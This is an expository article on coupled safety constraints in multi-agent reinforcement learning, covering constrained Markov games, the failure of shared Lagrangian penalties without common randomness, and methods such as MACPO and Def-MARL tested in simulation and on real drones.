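# Coupled Safety Constraints in Multi-Agent Systems

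## What makes a safety constraint coupled?

A safety constraint in a multi-agent system is coupled if the actions of more than one agent determine whether it holds. The agents may be robots, vehicles, controllers or programs that act at the same time in shared surroundings. For example, two robots must not collide, the buildings on one power line must not together draw more than the line can carry, and a fleet's total risk must stay within a limit. An agent that looks only at its own action cannot tell whether that action is safe under such a constraint. A rule that a drone must stay below a certain altitude is not coupled, because it applies to that drone whatever the others do. Work on coupled constraints draws on game theory, control theory and reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward.

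*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) describes the smallest example, in which two agents each choose 0 or 1 and only the pair (1, 1) is unsafe. Each agent can safely choose 1 only if the other chooses 0. Banning 1 for both agents would prevent (1, 1), but it would also rule out the safe pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the team earns its highest reward at (1, 0), the ban makes that reward unreachable.

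Separate permissions for each agent cannot allow all three safe pairs while ruling out (1, 1). If both agents may choose 1, they may do so at the same time, which is unsafe. At most one of them can therefore have that permission, so the team loses at least one of the safe pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1). A Cartesian safe set is a set of joint actions in which every combination of individually permitted actions is safe, and the three safe pairs do not form one. The largest Cartesian safe sets in the example contain two pairs each. One lets agent 1 choose either action and restricts agent 2 to 0, and the other does the reverse. Picking the right one requires knowing beforehand which agent will need to choose 1.

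### The general form

The usual model for such problems is the Markov game, in which several agents act at once in a shared state. At each step, every agent $i$ picks an action $a^i$, and these actions form the joint action $(a^1,\dots,a^n)$. The joint action and the current state $s$ determine each agent's reward and the probability of each possible next state. An agent's policy is its rule for picking actions, and the joint policy $\pi$ consists of all the agents' policies.

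A constrained Markov game adds a cost, a number that measures unsafe or wasteful behaviour, and a budget, the most of it that the designer allows. Zheng, Singh and Mangharam (2026), in *SafeDiSTL*, a method for training robot teams, start from the standard form:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t^1,\dots,a_t^n)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\, c(s_t,a_t^1,\dots,a_t^n)\Big]\le d$$

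The team's reward is $r$, the cost is $c$, the budget is $d$, and an episode lasts $H$ steps. The discount factor $\gamma$ is at most 1, and values below 1 make later steps count for less. The constraint is coupled because $c$ depends on every agent's action.

In the two-agent example, suppose the pair (1, 1) has cost 1, every other pair has cost 0, the agents play once, and the budget is 0.1. If agent 1 chooses 1 with probability $p$ and agent 2 independently does so with probability $q$, the expected cost is $pq$, so the constraint is $pq \le 0.1$. Agent 1 can then choose 1 at most 20% of the time if agent 2 chooses it half the time, and at most 10% of the time if agent 2 always chooses it. Any $p$ up to 0.1 is safe whatever agent 2 does, but whether a higher $p$ is safe depends on $q$.

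*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) describes the single-agent version, the constrained Markov decision process. The constraint has the same form but isn't coupled, because the cost $c(s,a)$ depends on only one agent's action $a$. If the agent exceeds the cost limit, it can change its own behaviour until it meets the limit, and no teammate's adjustment will undo the correction.

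Agents can also affect one another's safety more indirectly, by changing the state that others will face. In *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021) give each agent a cost that depends only on the state and its own action. In their example, a car runs a red light. The other cars may be in no danger of hitting a pedestrian at that moment, but the resulting traffic can soon create hazards for them. Each agent's total cost therefore still depends on the others, but with a delay. In this setting, they could prove that each agent can keep within its own limits by estimating its own costs, as long as all agents change their policies in small enough steps.

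The distinction between the two kinds of coupling depends partly on how the modeller assigns costs. A modeller can assign the cost of a collision to the resulting "collided" state, so that the cost no longer depends directly on anyone's action, but this gives a car about to enter the junction no more information than it had before.

Altman, Avrachenkov and colleagues (2008), in *Constrained cost-coupled stochastic games with independent state processes*, studied the mirror image of the red-light case. There each player controls a state of its own, which nobody else can influence, and the players meet only in their costs and constraints. Their example is a set of mobile phones that transmit to one base station, where each phone's signal is interference for the rest. (In that example the constraint itself, a cap on each phone's average power, is private. The general model allows constraints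 that depend on everyone.)

### Collisions, shared resources and shared risk

Collision avoidance is the most familiar coupled constraint. In *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games*, Alatur, He and colleagues (2023) explain the term "coupled" using a road junction, where deciding whether a set of actions causes a crash requires knowing the actions of all the cars. The requirement is usually pairwise and instantaneous, meaning that the distance between any two vehicles must stay above a safe minimum at every moment. Ten vehicles make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950, although at any time most pairs are too far apart to matter.

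Shared resource limits have a different structure, a sum over agents. Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson (2026), in *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus*, consider buildings that schedule their own electricity use under one grid capacity. What one building does has no effect on the temperature or the appliances of another. Only the total links them:

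$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} V_1^i(\pi^i)\le c$$

Here $V_1^i(\pi^i)$ is the long-run average consumption of building $i$ under its policy, and $c$ is now the capacity. The problem does not split into $N$ separate ones, because no building can tell from its own meter how much of the saving it should make. In the experiments, buildings that did not communicate stayed within capacity only by postponing their demand indefinitely. When neighbours exchanged a single number, a running price for capacity, the same trained policies stayed within capacity and met demand.

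A collective risk budget limits a probability defined over the whole fleet. *Multi-Agent Chance-Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path with Application to Risk-Aware Intelligent Intersection* (2022) defines risk at a junction as the probability that any pair of vehicles collides at any time during the run, and caps it. That probability is hard to compute, so planners commonly replace it with the sum of the separate risks, which is never smaller and therefore errs on the safe side. If ten vehicles each run an independent 1% risk, the sum is 10% and the true chance of at least one accident is 9.6%. For a hundred such vehicles, the sum is 100% and the true chance is 63%. The sum greatly overestimates the risk only when the total is already high.

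*Risk-Bounded Multi-Agent Visual Navigation via Iterative Risk Allocation* (Parimi and Williams, 2025) works with such a sum and shows why equal shares are a poor default. In a search-and-rescue mission, one robot may have to enter a hazardous zone while the others stay on safe ground. Suppose five robots share a risk budget of 10%, the dangerous route carries a 6% risk, and the other four routes carry 0.5% each. The total is 8%, which is within the budget, but a uniform limit of 2% per robot would forbid the mission. Pooling can, however, leave one robot with nearly all the risk. The planner also relies on risk estimates learned by a neural network, so its guarantee depends on their accuracy.

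### Limits that must always hold and limits on an average

A budget of $d$ can mean that the cost never exceeds $d$, or that it does not exceed $d$ on average. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) count seven formulations in common use in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The most popular is an average limit, which bounds the expected total cost, as in the formula above. Among the strictest is a hard limit, which bounds the cost of every step with probability one.

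*Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2023) gives a two-step example in which two agents have the same average spending and reward, but only one stays within the budget $B$ in every episode. The first step costs either $B$ or nothing, with equal probability. At the second step, the agent can spend $B$ to earn a large reward, or spend nothing and earn nothing. One agent spends at the second step only if the first was free, so it spends exactly $B$ in every episode and earns the reward half the time. The other ignores what it has already spent and decides by a coin toss. It also earns the reward half the time and spends $B$ on average, but it spends $2B$ in a quarter of episodes.

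The two agents have the same expected reward and the same expected cost, so a learner constrained by an average limit does not favor the careful one. McMahan and Zhu then make the first cost rarer and larger while keeping the average the same. If that cost is $50B$ and occurs once in a hundred episodes, the careless agent still meets its average limit, but one episode in two hundred has a total cost of $51B$. Lowering the budget does not solve the problem, because in the original example it would have to fall to $B/2$, and the agent would then never take the rewarding action.

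Hard and average limits can lead to different behavior even in a simple task. In *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021), an agent gains one unit of reward and one unit of damage each time it goes left, and the episode ends when it goes right. If damage may never exceed 5 units, the best policy always goes left five times and then stops. If damage only has to stay within 5 units on average across episodes, the best policy goes left with probability 5/6 at each turn. One episode in six then ends with no damage, and about 13% end with more than 10 units.

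Chance constraints, which limit the probability that anything goes wrong, lie in between. Wachi and colleagues note that the probability of ever entering an unsafe state is at most the expected number of visits to unsafe states, so a tight enough average limit implies a chance limit. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of humanoid and flying robots, points out that the two are still not equivalent. A chance limit also doesn't restrict how large a failure can be, so an agent that has already exceeded its budget gains nothing under that limit by avoiding further violations.

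A hard limit is clearly right for collisions, while an average limit may be enough for an electricity cap if the equipment tolerates short peaks, as Amaya-Corredor and colleagues assume. Policies that satisfy hard limits are difficult to compute, though. *Anytime-Constrained Equilibria in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2025) proves that even with two players and a single state, deciding whether any joint policy respects hard budgets is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. McMahan also encountered the difficulty in the 0/1 example, because the safe joint actions need not form a Cartesian set once each player's remaining budget depends on what the others do.

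### Enforcement, responsibility and blame

Under centralised enforcement, one component receives the joint action and can change it before it takes effect. In the 0/1 example, it allows three pairs and alters only (1, 1), so the team keeps its best outcome. This component can be a shield, which is computed from a model and a safety rule and blocks or replaces unsafe actions. However, every agent must send its choice to the component and receive a reply before any agent acts.

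Under decentralised enforcement, each agent restricts its own actions using only what it knows. Without any prior agreement, both agents in the example must give up choosing 1. They can do better with a contract, which is a set of promises they can rely on. If agent 2 has promised always to choose 0, agent 1 is free to choose 1. Enforcement can be decentralised regardless of how the agents were trained. Zheng and colleagues' robots learn using a component that has access to the whole team's state, but afterwards each robot acts on its own observations.

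Someone has to bear the burden of the limit, no matter who enforces it. A responsibility share is the part of the effort or penalty that a designer assigns to an agent beforehand, such as the 6% of risk for the robot that enters the hazardous zone. Blame is the part of a violation attributed to an agent afterward, and it can differ from the agent's share. If both agents choose 1 without an agreement, either could have prevented the violation by choosing 0, so the outcome gives no reason to blame one more than the other. If agent 2 had promised to choose 0, the same outcome would be agent 2's fault.

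Zheng and colleagues describe three warehouse robots carrying one large payload towards an obstacle. To get past it, one robot has to push sideways while the other two keep pushing forward. If all three receive the same penalty for the collision, their corrections conflict and the team gets stuck. Their method estimates how strongly each robot's action influenced the violation and divides the penalty accordingly.

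### From constrained games to learning agents

The theory of constrained Markov games is older than the learning methods. Eitan Altman and Adam Shwartz developed it in a 2000 paper and gave conditions under which an equilibrium exists when players jointly control one state that they can all observe. Altman and colleagues extended the result in 2008 to players with separate, private states. Their proof assumes that every player has some policy that meets its own constraints with some margin, whatever the others do. This assumption holds in the two-agent example, where choosing 0 is such a policy, but fails for a car that can no longer brake before the junction.

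Learning methods came later. When Gu and colleagues published theirs in 2021, they found very few algorithms for safe multi-agent learning and no common benchmark, so they built a benchmark. Alatur and colleagues studied agents with their own goals in 2023, using a concept related to the generalised Nash equilibrium, which is a joint choice of actions where no agent can do better for itself by switching to another allowed action. Learning methods have been hard to scale. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues list four earlier constrained methods for agents that affect one another's states, and the largest experiment among them had 20 agents. Their own experiments reached 1,000 agents, but they assumed that the agents' states are independent. Zheng and colleagues observed in October 2026 that existing work on constrained multi-agent learning still generally assumes a separate, well-defined cost for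 each agent, rather than a cost that belongs to the team as a whole.

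## Why can a shared penalty fail to make a team safe?

A common way to train agents under an average limit is to charge them for cost. The training program subtracts a multiple of the cost from the reward, and the agents learn to maximise what remains. The multiple is the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, which works as a price per unit of cost. Designers rarely know the right price in advance, so the program adjusts it in rounds. Round $k$ has two steps:

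$$\pi_k\in\arg\max_{\pi}\big[R(\pi)-\lambda_k\,C(\pi)\big],\qquad \lambda_{k+1}=\max\{0,\ \lambda_k+\beta\,(C(\pi_k)-d)\}$$

In the first step, the agents learn a joint policy $\pi_k$ that maximises the expected reward $R$ minus the penalty weight times the expected cost $C$. In the second, the program raises the weight if the cost is over the budget $d$ and lowers it if the cost is under, though never below zero. The step size $\beta$ scales each change. With a budget of 10, a cost of 14 and a step size of 0.05, the weight rises by $0.05 \times (14 - 10) = 0.2$.

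In practice, the agents do not finish learning before each change in the penalty weight. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* (Khan and Subramanian, 2023), a framework for training teams under a central supervisor, changes the weight much more slowly than the policies, so the agents have nearly settled each time it changes. Researchers call this the Lagrangian or primal-dual method. It is attractive because, at any fixed weight, the agents face an ordinary unconstrained learning problem, for which good algorithms already exist.

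### Why the method works for one agent

Suppose the agent is penalized only for cost above the budget $d$ and credited for cost below it, so that its score is $R-\lambda(C-d)$. Compared with $R-\lambda C$, this adds $\lambda d$ to every policy's score, so the best policy stays the same. A policy within the budget now scores at least its own reward. The highest score at any $\lambda \ge 0$ is therefore at least the reward of the best safe policy, so each $\lambda$ gives an upper bound on the reward the agent can safely achieve. Adjusting $\lambda$ amounts to searching for the lowest such bound. Strong duality holds if the lowest bound equals the best safe reward. Otherwise, the difference is the duality gap.

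Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that strong duality holds for a single agent if rewards are bounded and some policy strictly satisfies every constraint (Slater's condition).

Their proof depends on mixing policies. Suppose a delivery robot can earn a reward of 6 at no cost with a cautious policy, or 10 at a cost of 1 with a bold one. It could toss a coin before each run to choose between them. For a single agent, there is always a third policy that takes each action in each state as often, on average, as the coin-tossing robot would. Reward and cost depend only on these frequencies, so the third policy averages a reward of 8 and a cost of 0.5. A graph of the best reward against the cost budget therefore never dips below the straight line between any two of its points. The slope of such a graph at the chosen budget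 is the right penalty per unit of cost, and with that penalty no policy scores higher than the best safe one.

Neural networks can only approximate these policies, but Paternain and colleagues show that a good approximation loses little. If a network can match any policy to within $\epsilon$, the frequencies are off by at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. At $\gamma=0.99$ the error can be as large as $100\epsilon$, but it still shrinks to zero as the network improves.

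### A game in which the penalty fails

Alatur and colleagues found a game for two agents in which strong duality fails. The agents play once, each chooses a first or a second action, and both receive the same reward:

| | Agent 2: first action | Agent 2: second action |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: first action | reward 3, cost 0 | reward 2, cost 0 |
| Agent 1: second action | reward 2, cost 0 | reward 4, cost 1 |

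The average cost must be at most 1/2. If the agents choose the second action independently, with probabilities $p$ and $q$, their expected reward is $3-p-q+3pq$ and the constraint is $pq\le 1/2$. At the limit, $pq=1/2$ and the reward is $4.5-(p+q)$. The sum $p+q$ is smallest when $p=q$, so the best choice is $p=q=\sqrt{1/2}\approx 0.707$, which gives a reward of about 3.09, only slightly more than the 3 that the agents earn by always choosing the first action.

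A penalty of $\lambda$ lowers the reward for "both second" to $4-\lambda$ and leaves the other three rewards unchanged. When the penalty is below 1, the best joint action is "both second". Its cost is 1, twice the budget, so the penalty rises. When the penalty is above 1, the best joint action is "both first", which has zero cost, so the penalty falls. If the penalty starts at 0.9 and the step size is 0.4, it rises to 1.1, falls back to 0.9, and repeats this cycle forever, so the team keeps switching between the two joint actions. A smaller step size makes the penalty swing less but doesn't stop the switching.

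When the penalty weight is exactly 1, the two policies tie. "Both first" scores $3+0.5$, including the credit for its unused budget, and "both second" scores $4-0.5$. The lowest bound is therefore 3.5, and the duality gap is about 0.41. Alatur and colleagues point out that both policies solve the penalised problem at this weight, although only one is safe.

Changing the penalty weight would not help the method find the best safe policy. That policy uses exactly the whole budget, so it gets neither a penalty nor a credit and scores 3.09 at every weight, while one of the two extreme policies always scores at least 3.5. Tightening the budget doesn't help either, because the two extreme policies still tie at a weight of 1 for any budget between 0 and 1. With a budget of 0.1, the unsafe policy would still appear in about one round in ten.

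A designer could keep the penalty fixed at 1.5. The best policy would then be "both first", which is safe and earns only 0.09 less reward than the best that independent agents can do. But choosing 1.5 requires knowing the rewards, which the automatic adjustment was supposed to make unnecessary.

Agents that learn by small individual steps may never reach the best joint action. If agent 2 always chooses the second action, agent 1 gains $2-\lambda$ by choosing it too. Neither agent leaves the unsafe pair of actions on its own until the penalty $\lambda$ passes 2, twice the level at which the team should switch. Once both have moved to the first action, either would lose 1 by switching back alone, so they stay there even if the penalty drops to zero. This team ends up safe, but only after a long period over budget.

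### What a shared coin changes

Suppose both agents see the same coin toss and choose the first action on heads and the second on tails. Their average reward is 3.5 and their average cost is 1/2, so they reach the bound they could not reach before. The gap of 0.41 was therefore due to the lack of common randomness. If each agent instead tosses its own coin, all four pairs of actions are equally likely. The average cost falls to 1/4, but the average reward falls to 2.75 because the agents choose mismatched actions half the time.

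The best rewards at other budgets show how the shape of the problem changes:

| Average cost allowed | Best reward with independent choices | Best reward with a shared coin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.00 | 3.25 |
| 0.50 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| 0.75 | 3.52 | 3.75 |
| 1.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

The shared coin is weighted to match the budget, so with a budget of 0.25 it lands tails a quarter of the time. With a shared coin, the best reward rises in a straight line as the budget grows. With independent choices, it stays at 3 until the budget reaches 4/9 and then rises more and more steeply, so it dips below the line. Mixing rules out this dip for a single agent.

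Chen, Zhou and Huang (2024), in *On the Hardness of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found the same obstacle in games with many states. If a single controller chose everyone's actions, its problem would be a linear program, which computers solve efficiently, because reward, cost and the rules of the environment are all linear in the frequencies of states and joint actions. When agents act independently, the probability of a joint action in each state must also equal the product of the probabilities with which the agents choose their parts of it. The shared coin breaks this condition because it produces "both second" half the time, while two independent agents who each choose the second action half the time would produce that pair only a quarter of the time. The condition is quadratic, and Chen and colleagues know of no polynomial-time algorithm for the resulting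 problem.

A shared penalty is much safer for an average cap on total consumption than for a cost that arises only when agents' actions coincide, such as a collision. The cost in the game is of the second kind, because it depends on $pq$, which measures how often the agents choose the second action at the same moment. Suppose instead that two buildings each draw one unit of power, with probabilities $p$ and $q$. Their expected total is $p+q$, whether or not they draw at the same time. If the rewards also add up and no building affects another's state, as Amaya-Corredor and colleagues assume for their power grid, a shared coin brings no advantage. Each building can mix its own policies privately, and the single-agent argument still applies.

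### Theorems that seem to say the opposite

*A Strong Duality Result for Cooperative Decentralized Constrained POMDPs* (Khan and Subramanian, December 2023) proves that strong duality holds for teams that minimise one long-run cost while keeping others within limits. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent cannot see the full state. In these teams, each agent has private observations, and all agents share some common ones. The two-agent game appears to contradict this result.

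The explanation is that their theorem lets a team randomise jointly. Before the first step, the team draws one policy for each agent from a single joint distribution. Each agent then follows its own policy and makes any further random choices independently. In the two-agent game, the team can use the shared coin to draw "both first" or "both second" with equal probability. The theorem therefore applies to the team that can earn 3.5, while Alatur and colleagues' result applies to the team that can earn only 3.09.

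Earlier versions of the theorem, in Khan and Subramanian's *A Strong Duality Result for Constrained POMDPs with Multiple Cooperative Agents* (2023) and their longer preprint on training, claimed to cover agents with no common randomness. The two-agent game is a counterexample. If the agents play it once and then enter a state where nothing further earns reward or incurs cost, all the assumptions hold, yet the gap of 0.41 remains. The error is in a step that applies a minimax theorem, a result about when the order of maximising and minimising does not matter. The step requires the average of any two permitted mixtures to be permitted too, but the average of "both first" and "both second" is the shared coin, which independent agents cannot produce. The conference version uses joint draws instead. *On Equivalence Between Decentralized Policy-Profile Mixtures and Behavioral Coordination Policies*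 (2025), also by Khan and Subramanian, notes that duality may fail when agents randomise independently.

The 2025 paper also shows which kinds of randomness matter. An agent can achieve the same outcomes by randomising at every step as by privately picking a fixed plan at random at the start. A joint draw of the agents' plans allows more outcomes, and restricting it to deterministic plans rules out none of them. When the number of possible observations is finite, one joint draw before the team starts can achieve everything a coordinator could by watching the common observations and telling each agent how to respond to its private ones.

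Real agents must all receive the same draw for this to work. Khan and Subramanian suggest that one agent make the draw and tell the rest. Designers could also load the same random seed into every robot before departure. The agents can often share very little information, since with one budget a mixture of two joint plans is enough. However, an agent may miss the message or restart with a different seed. In the two-agent game this only lowers the reward to 2, but if two cars use a shared coin to decide which crosses a junction first, a mismatch can send both forward.

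Even when every agent receives the same random draw, the team meets the limit only on average. In the two-agent game, the team exceeds the limit of 1/2 whenever the coin shows tails.

### Training when there is a gap

Strong duality doesn't guarantee that training will return a safe policy, even with one agent. Khan and Subramanian warn that a policy can be optimal under the right penalty weight and still break the constraints, because several policies may score equally well and the weight doesn't determine how to mix them. They expect this to matter less during learning, since the weight keeps changing in response to violations. In the two-agent game, those changes make the team alternate.

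The alternation can still be useful if designers keep the policies from every round. Half of the rounds end in "both first" and half in "both second". If the agents draw one shared round number in use and all run their policies from that round, they average a reward of 3.5 at a cost of 1/2. If each agent draws its own round number, they average 2.75, as they do with private coins. If designers keep only the last round's policies, whether the team is safe depends on when training stopped. The average cost over training is within the budget in all three cases, so designers cannot use it to tell whether the team will be safe in use. They have to test the final policies with the same shared or private randomness that the agents will have in use.

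Chen, Zhou and Huang reanalysed the primal-dual method without assuming strong duality. The slides for their paper, *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give a guarantee with two error terms, one that shrinks with more rounds and one that stays as large as the duality gap. They also propose a method without penalty weights. If the team violates a constraint by more than a set tolerance, every agent adjusts its policy to reduce that violation. Otherwise, every agent adjusts its policy to increase the reward.

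This second method also has a permanent error, which depends on how much the effect of agents changing together differs from the sum of the effects of each changing alone. In Alatur and colleagues' game, two agents who switch together from the first action to the second gain 1, although each would lose 1 by switching alone. Chen and colleagues compared the two methods on two examples. In one, the primal-dual method ended with an unsafe policy while the second method found the best one. In the other, the primal-dual method found the best policy in a single round while the second method ended with an unsafe one.

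In *A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization*, Kahe and Kebriaei (2024) accept the gap and look for the best penalty weight without a central trainer. Each agent keeps its own estimate of the weight, applies it to its own contribution to the constraint, and exchanges information with its neighbours until the estimates agree. The agents must be able to observe one another's actions. Kahe and Kebriaei prove that the estimates converge to a common value and that the policies settle at an equilibrium, and they analyse how far that equilibrium can fall short of the true optimum. Agreement on a weight does not ensure safety, since two agents who agree on a weight of 1 in the two-agent game still have no reason to prefer the safe pair.

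The counterexample shows that the penalty method can fail, but not how often it does. Alatur and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies got good experimental results with it on cooperative teams, though without guarantees. Their alternative starts from a safe joint policy and lets one agent at a time improve within the constraint. In the two-agent game, a team that starts at "both first" stays there because neither agent can gain by moving alone, so the team remains safe and earns 3.

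## How well do trained teams stay within their limits?

Before Alatur and colleagues, Gu and colleagues had also let one agent at a time change its policy. Their 2021 method, MACPO (multi-agent constrained policy optimisation), is for teams in which each agent has its own cost limits. In each round, the agents update in a random order. Each agent looks for a policy that earns the team more reward, given the changes that earlier agents have just made. The new policy must stay close to the agent's old one, keep the agent within its own limits and leave its teammates within theirs.

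As in the red-light example, agents can raise one another's costs only through later states. Gu and colleagues proved a bound on this effect:

$$J^i(\bar\pi)\ \le\ J^i(\pi)+L^i(\bar\pi^i)+\nu^i\sum_{h=1}^{n}D(\pi^h,\bar\pi^h),\qquad \nu^i=\frac{4\gamma\,\max|A^i|}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $J^i$ is agent $i$'s expected total cost, $\pi$ is the old joint policy and $\bar\pi$ is the new one. $L^i$ estimates how much agent $i$'s own change will add to its cost. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, between an agent's old and new policies in the state where they differ most. The sum adds these divergences across the team. $\nu^i$ depends on the discount factor $\gamma$ and on $\max|A^i|$, the most that a single action can move agent $i$'s expected total cost away from its average.

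If the team starts within all its limits and computes these quantities exactly, its reward never falls and every later policy satisfies the constraints. But the steps have to be tiny. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\max|A^i|=1$, the factor $\nu^i$ is 39,600. Suppose an agent is one unit below its limit and only one teammate, which currently chooses between two actions equally often, changes its policy. The bound lets that teammate raise the probability of one action from 50% to about 50.4%. If ten agents split the one unit equally, each can raise it to only 50.1%.

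### What the neural-network version gives up

The version that Gu and colleagues trained takes larger steps and loses the guarantee. It limits the average difference between an agent's old and new policies over sampled states, so the policy can still change a lot in a rare state. It approximates reward and cost with linear functions. It also replaces the sum over agents in the constraint with a fixed maximum step size, so each agent checks only its own estimated cost, and only the step size limits the combined effect of its teammates' changes.

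An update can therefore push an agent over its limit. When that happens, the agent takes a recovery step that lowers its cost and ignores reward. The same paper introduced a simpler method, MAPPO-Lagrangian, which gives each agent its own penalty weights and makes a few small adjustments per round.

To test MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, Gu and colleagues built two benchmarks, Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo and Safe Multi-Agent Robosuite, in which several agents control different parts of simulated robots. In one task, four agents steer an ant-like robot along a corridor, and each agent receives a cost of 1 for every step in which the robot is within 1.8 metres of a wall or has toppled over. Over five training runs with different random seeds, both methods started with unsafe policies and reduced the cost to about zero. Three methods that ignore costs (IPPO, MAPPO and HAPPO) kept violating the limits.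 HAPPO earned at least as much reward as the safe methods on every task, so staying within the limits meant giving up some reward. MAPPO-Lagrangian generally earned more than MACPO but kept to the limits less exactly early in training.

In the MuJoCo tasks, the agents are parts of connected bodies that must avoid a wall or a moving obstacle, so the tasks do not test whether separate vehicles can avoid each other. The results also do not show that training can adjust the penalty weight to a suitable value. Zhang, So and colleagues (2025) point out in *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* that the official code for MAPPO-Lagrangian adjusts the weight at a rate of only $10^{-7}$. At that rate, a million updates with an average excess cost of 1 would move the weight by 0.1, so in practice the designer's starting value determines the penalty.

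### Training for zero violations

The penalty method works poorly when the budget is zero, as a hard limit on collisions requires. The measured violation is never negative, so the penalty weight can rise but never fall. As the weight grows, each remaining violation causes a larger change to the policy, and training becomes unstable. Def-MARL, a method by Zhang and colleagues, does not use a penalty weight.

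Def-MARL measures performance by a task cost, such as the distance between the team's goals and the nearest agents, which the team tries to minimise. It adds a number $z$, the task cost that the team may incur, and solves this problem:

$$\min_z\ z\quad\text{subject to}\quad \min_{\pi}\ \max\{\,h(\pi),\ J(\pi)-z\,\}\le 0$$

$J(\pi)$ is now the task cost under joint policy $\pi$, and $h(\pi)$ is the worst safety violation by any agent at any time, with negative values for safe behaviour. This is the epigraph form, named after the region on or above the graph of a function.

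Suppose a team of drones can fly through a gap quickly, at a task cost of 6, but two of them come 0.2 metres too close. A slower plan costs 9 and leaves 0.3 metres to spare. With an allowance of $z=7$, the fast plan scores $\max\{0.2,-1\}=0.2$ and the slow plan scores $\max\{-0.3,2\}=2$. The fast plan's score is lower but still positive, so the team cannot be safe at this allowance. With $z=9$, the fast plan still scores 0.2 and the slow plan scores 0, so the team chooses the slow plan. The smallest allowance that works is therefore 9. Unlike raising a penalty weight, raising $z$ does not magnify the effect of a violation on training.

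During training, a central program draws the allowance $z$ at random and teaches the agents a policy that takes $z$ as an input. At each step, $z$ shrinks by the task cost the team just incurred. Each agent also learns to predict its own worst future violation from what it can observe. After training, each agent searches for the smallest $z$ at which it predicts no violation. Zhang and colleagues proved that, under a mild assumption, the agents reach the central solution if they all adopt the largest of these values, which comes from the agent that needs the most caution.

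The proof requires exact predictions, but learned predictions contain errors. In a task where three agents spread out along a line, 93.4% of agents stayed safe for the whole run when they acted on the raw predictions. With a full safety margin, all agents stayed safe, but the average task cost rose from 0.102 to 0.127.

Zhang and colleagues compared Def-MARL with fixed-penalty methods and MAPPO-Lagrangian on eight simulated tasks, six with three simple moving agents and two with the MuJoCo robots. They trained each method three times and tested it from 32 starting positions. Def-MARL kept nearly 100% of agents safe at a low task cost, using the same settings on every task. The other methods could match its safety or its task cost, depending on their penalty, but not both. In the six tasks with three agents, between 97.9% and 99.0% of Def-MARL's agents stayed safe even without sharing their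 values of $z$, and sharing them made little difference.

### Trials with real drones

Zhang and colleagues also flew small Crazyflie quadcopters. In one task, three drones had to pass through a narrow corridor and cover a set of goals. In the other, two drones had to keep a moving target in sight without getting too close. The alternatives used model predictive control, which repeatedly plans a short way ahead using a model of how the drones move. Either one planner controlled all the drones, or each drone planned for itself and assumed the others would keep their current speed and direction.

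| Method | Corridor: successful runs | Inspection: safe runs | Inspection: average steps without sight of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Def-MARL | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 | 85.5 |
| One planner | 0 of 16 | 16 of 16 | 206 |
| One planner, goals assigned in advance | 14 of 16 | not tested | not tested |
| Separate planners, goals assigned in the corridor | 10 of 16 | 7 of 16 | 251 |

The single planner failed in the corridor because it left drones behind. The separate planners had safety failures, in which drones entered each other's safety radius but did not touch. Def-MARL also succeeded in all nine corridor runs with seven drones, which was all the team had.

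These are the best physical results for any trained method here, but 41 runs without a failure are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to 7% at 95% confidence, assuming the runs were independent and equally risky. No other learning method was tested in physical flights, so only the simulations support Def-MARL's advantage over MAPPO-Lagrangian. Zhang and colleagues add that their framework does not account for sensor noise, disturbances such as wind, or communication delays.

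Def-MARL also assumes that agents act at fixed intervals. *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the approach to agents that act at irregular times. In continuous time, a safety constraint makes the best achievable task cost jump between some neighbouring states, and the neural networks used for such problems learn only smooth functions well. The epigraph form turns the jump into a continuous change.

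Wang and colleagues also compute the smallest safe $z$ during training. The finished policy does not need $z$ as an input, so agents do not have to search for it at every step, but they can no longer change their allowance when they meet unexpected danger. The method outperformed earlier safe learning methods in simulated particle and MuJoCo tasks. Wang and colleagues proved that the underlying equation has exactly one solution, but this does not guarantee that a trained network will find it.

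### From small teams to large ones

Central training takes more computing resources as teams grow, and Zhang and colleagues ran out of graphics memory beyond 16 agents. A graph neural network can avoid this limit because it combines messages from any number of an agent's neighbours into an output of fixed size. A network trained on a small team can therefore control a large one.

Zhang and colleagues trained Def-MARL with eight agents and tested it with up to 512 at the same density. The share of agents that stayed safe for the whole run hardly changed, but the number of unsafe agents grew with the fleet:

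| Agents in the test | Agents that stayed safe | Expected unsafe agents per run |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 99.8% | 0.06 |
| 128 | 99.6% | 0.5 |
| 512 | 99.5% | 2.6 |

The rate looks excellent for an individual agent, but a typical run with 512 agents would break a rule that no agent in the fleet may collide.

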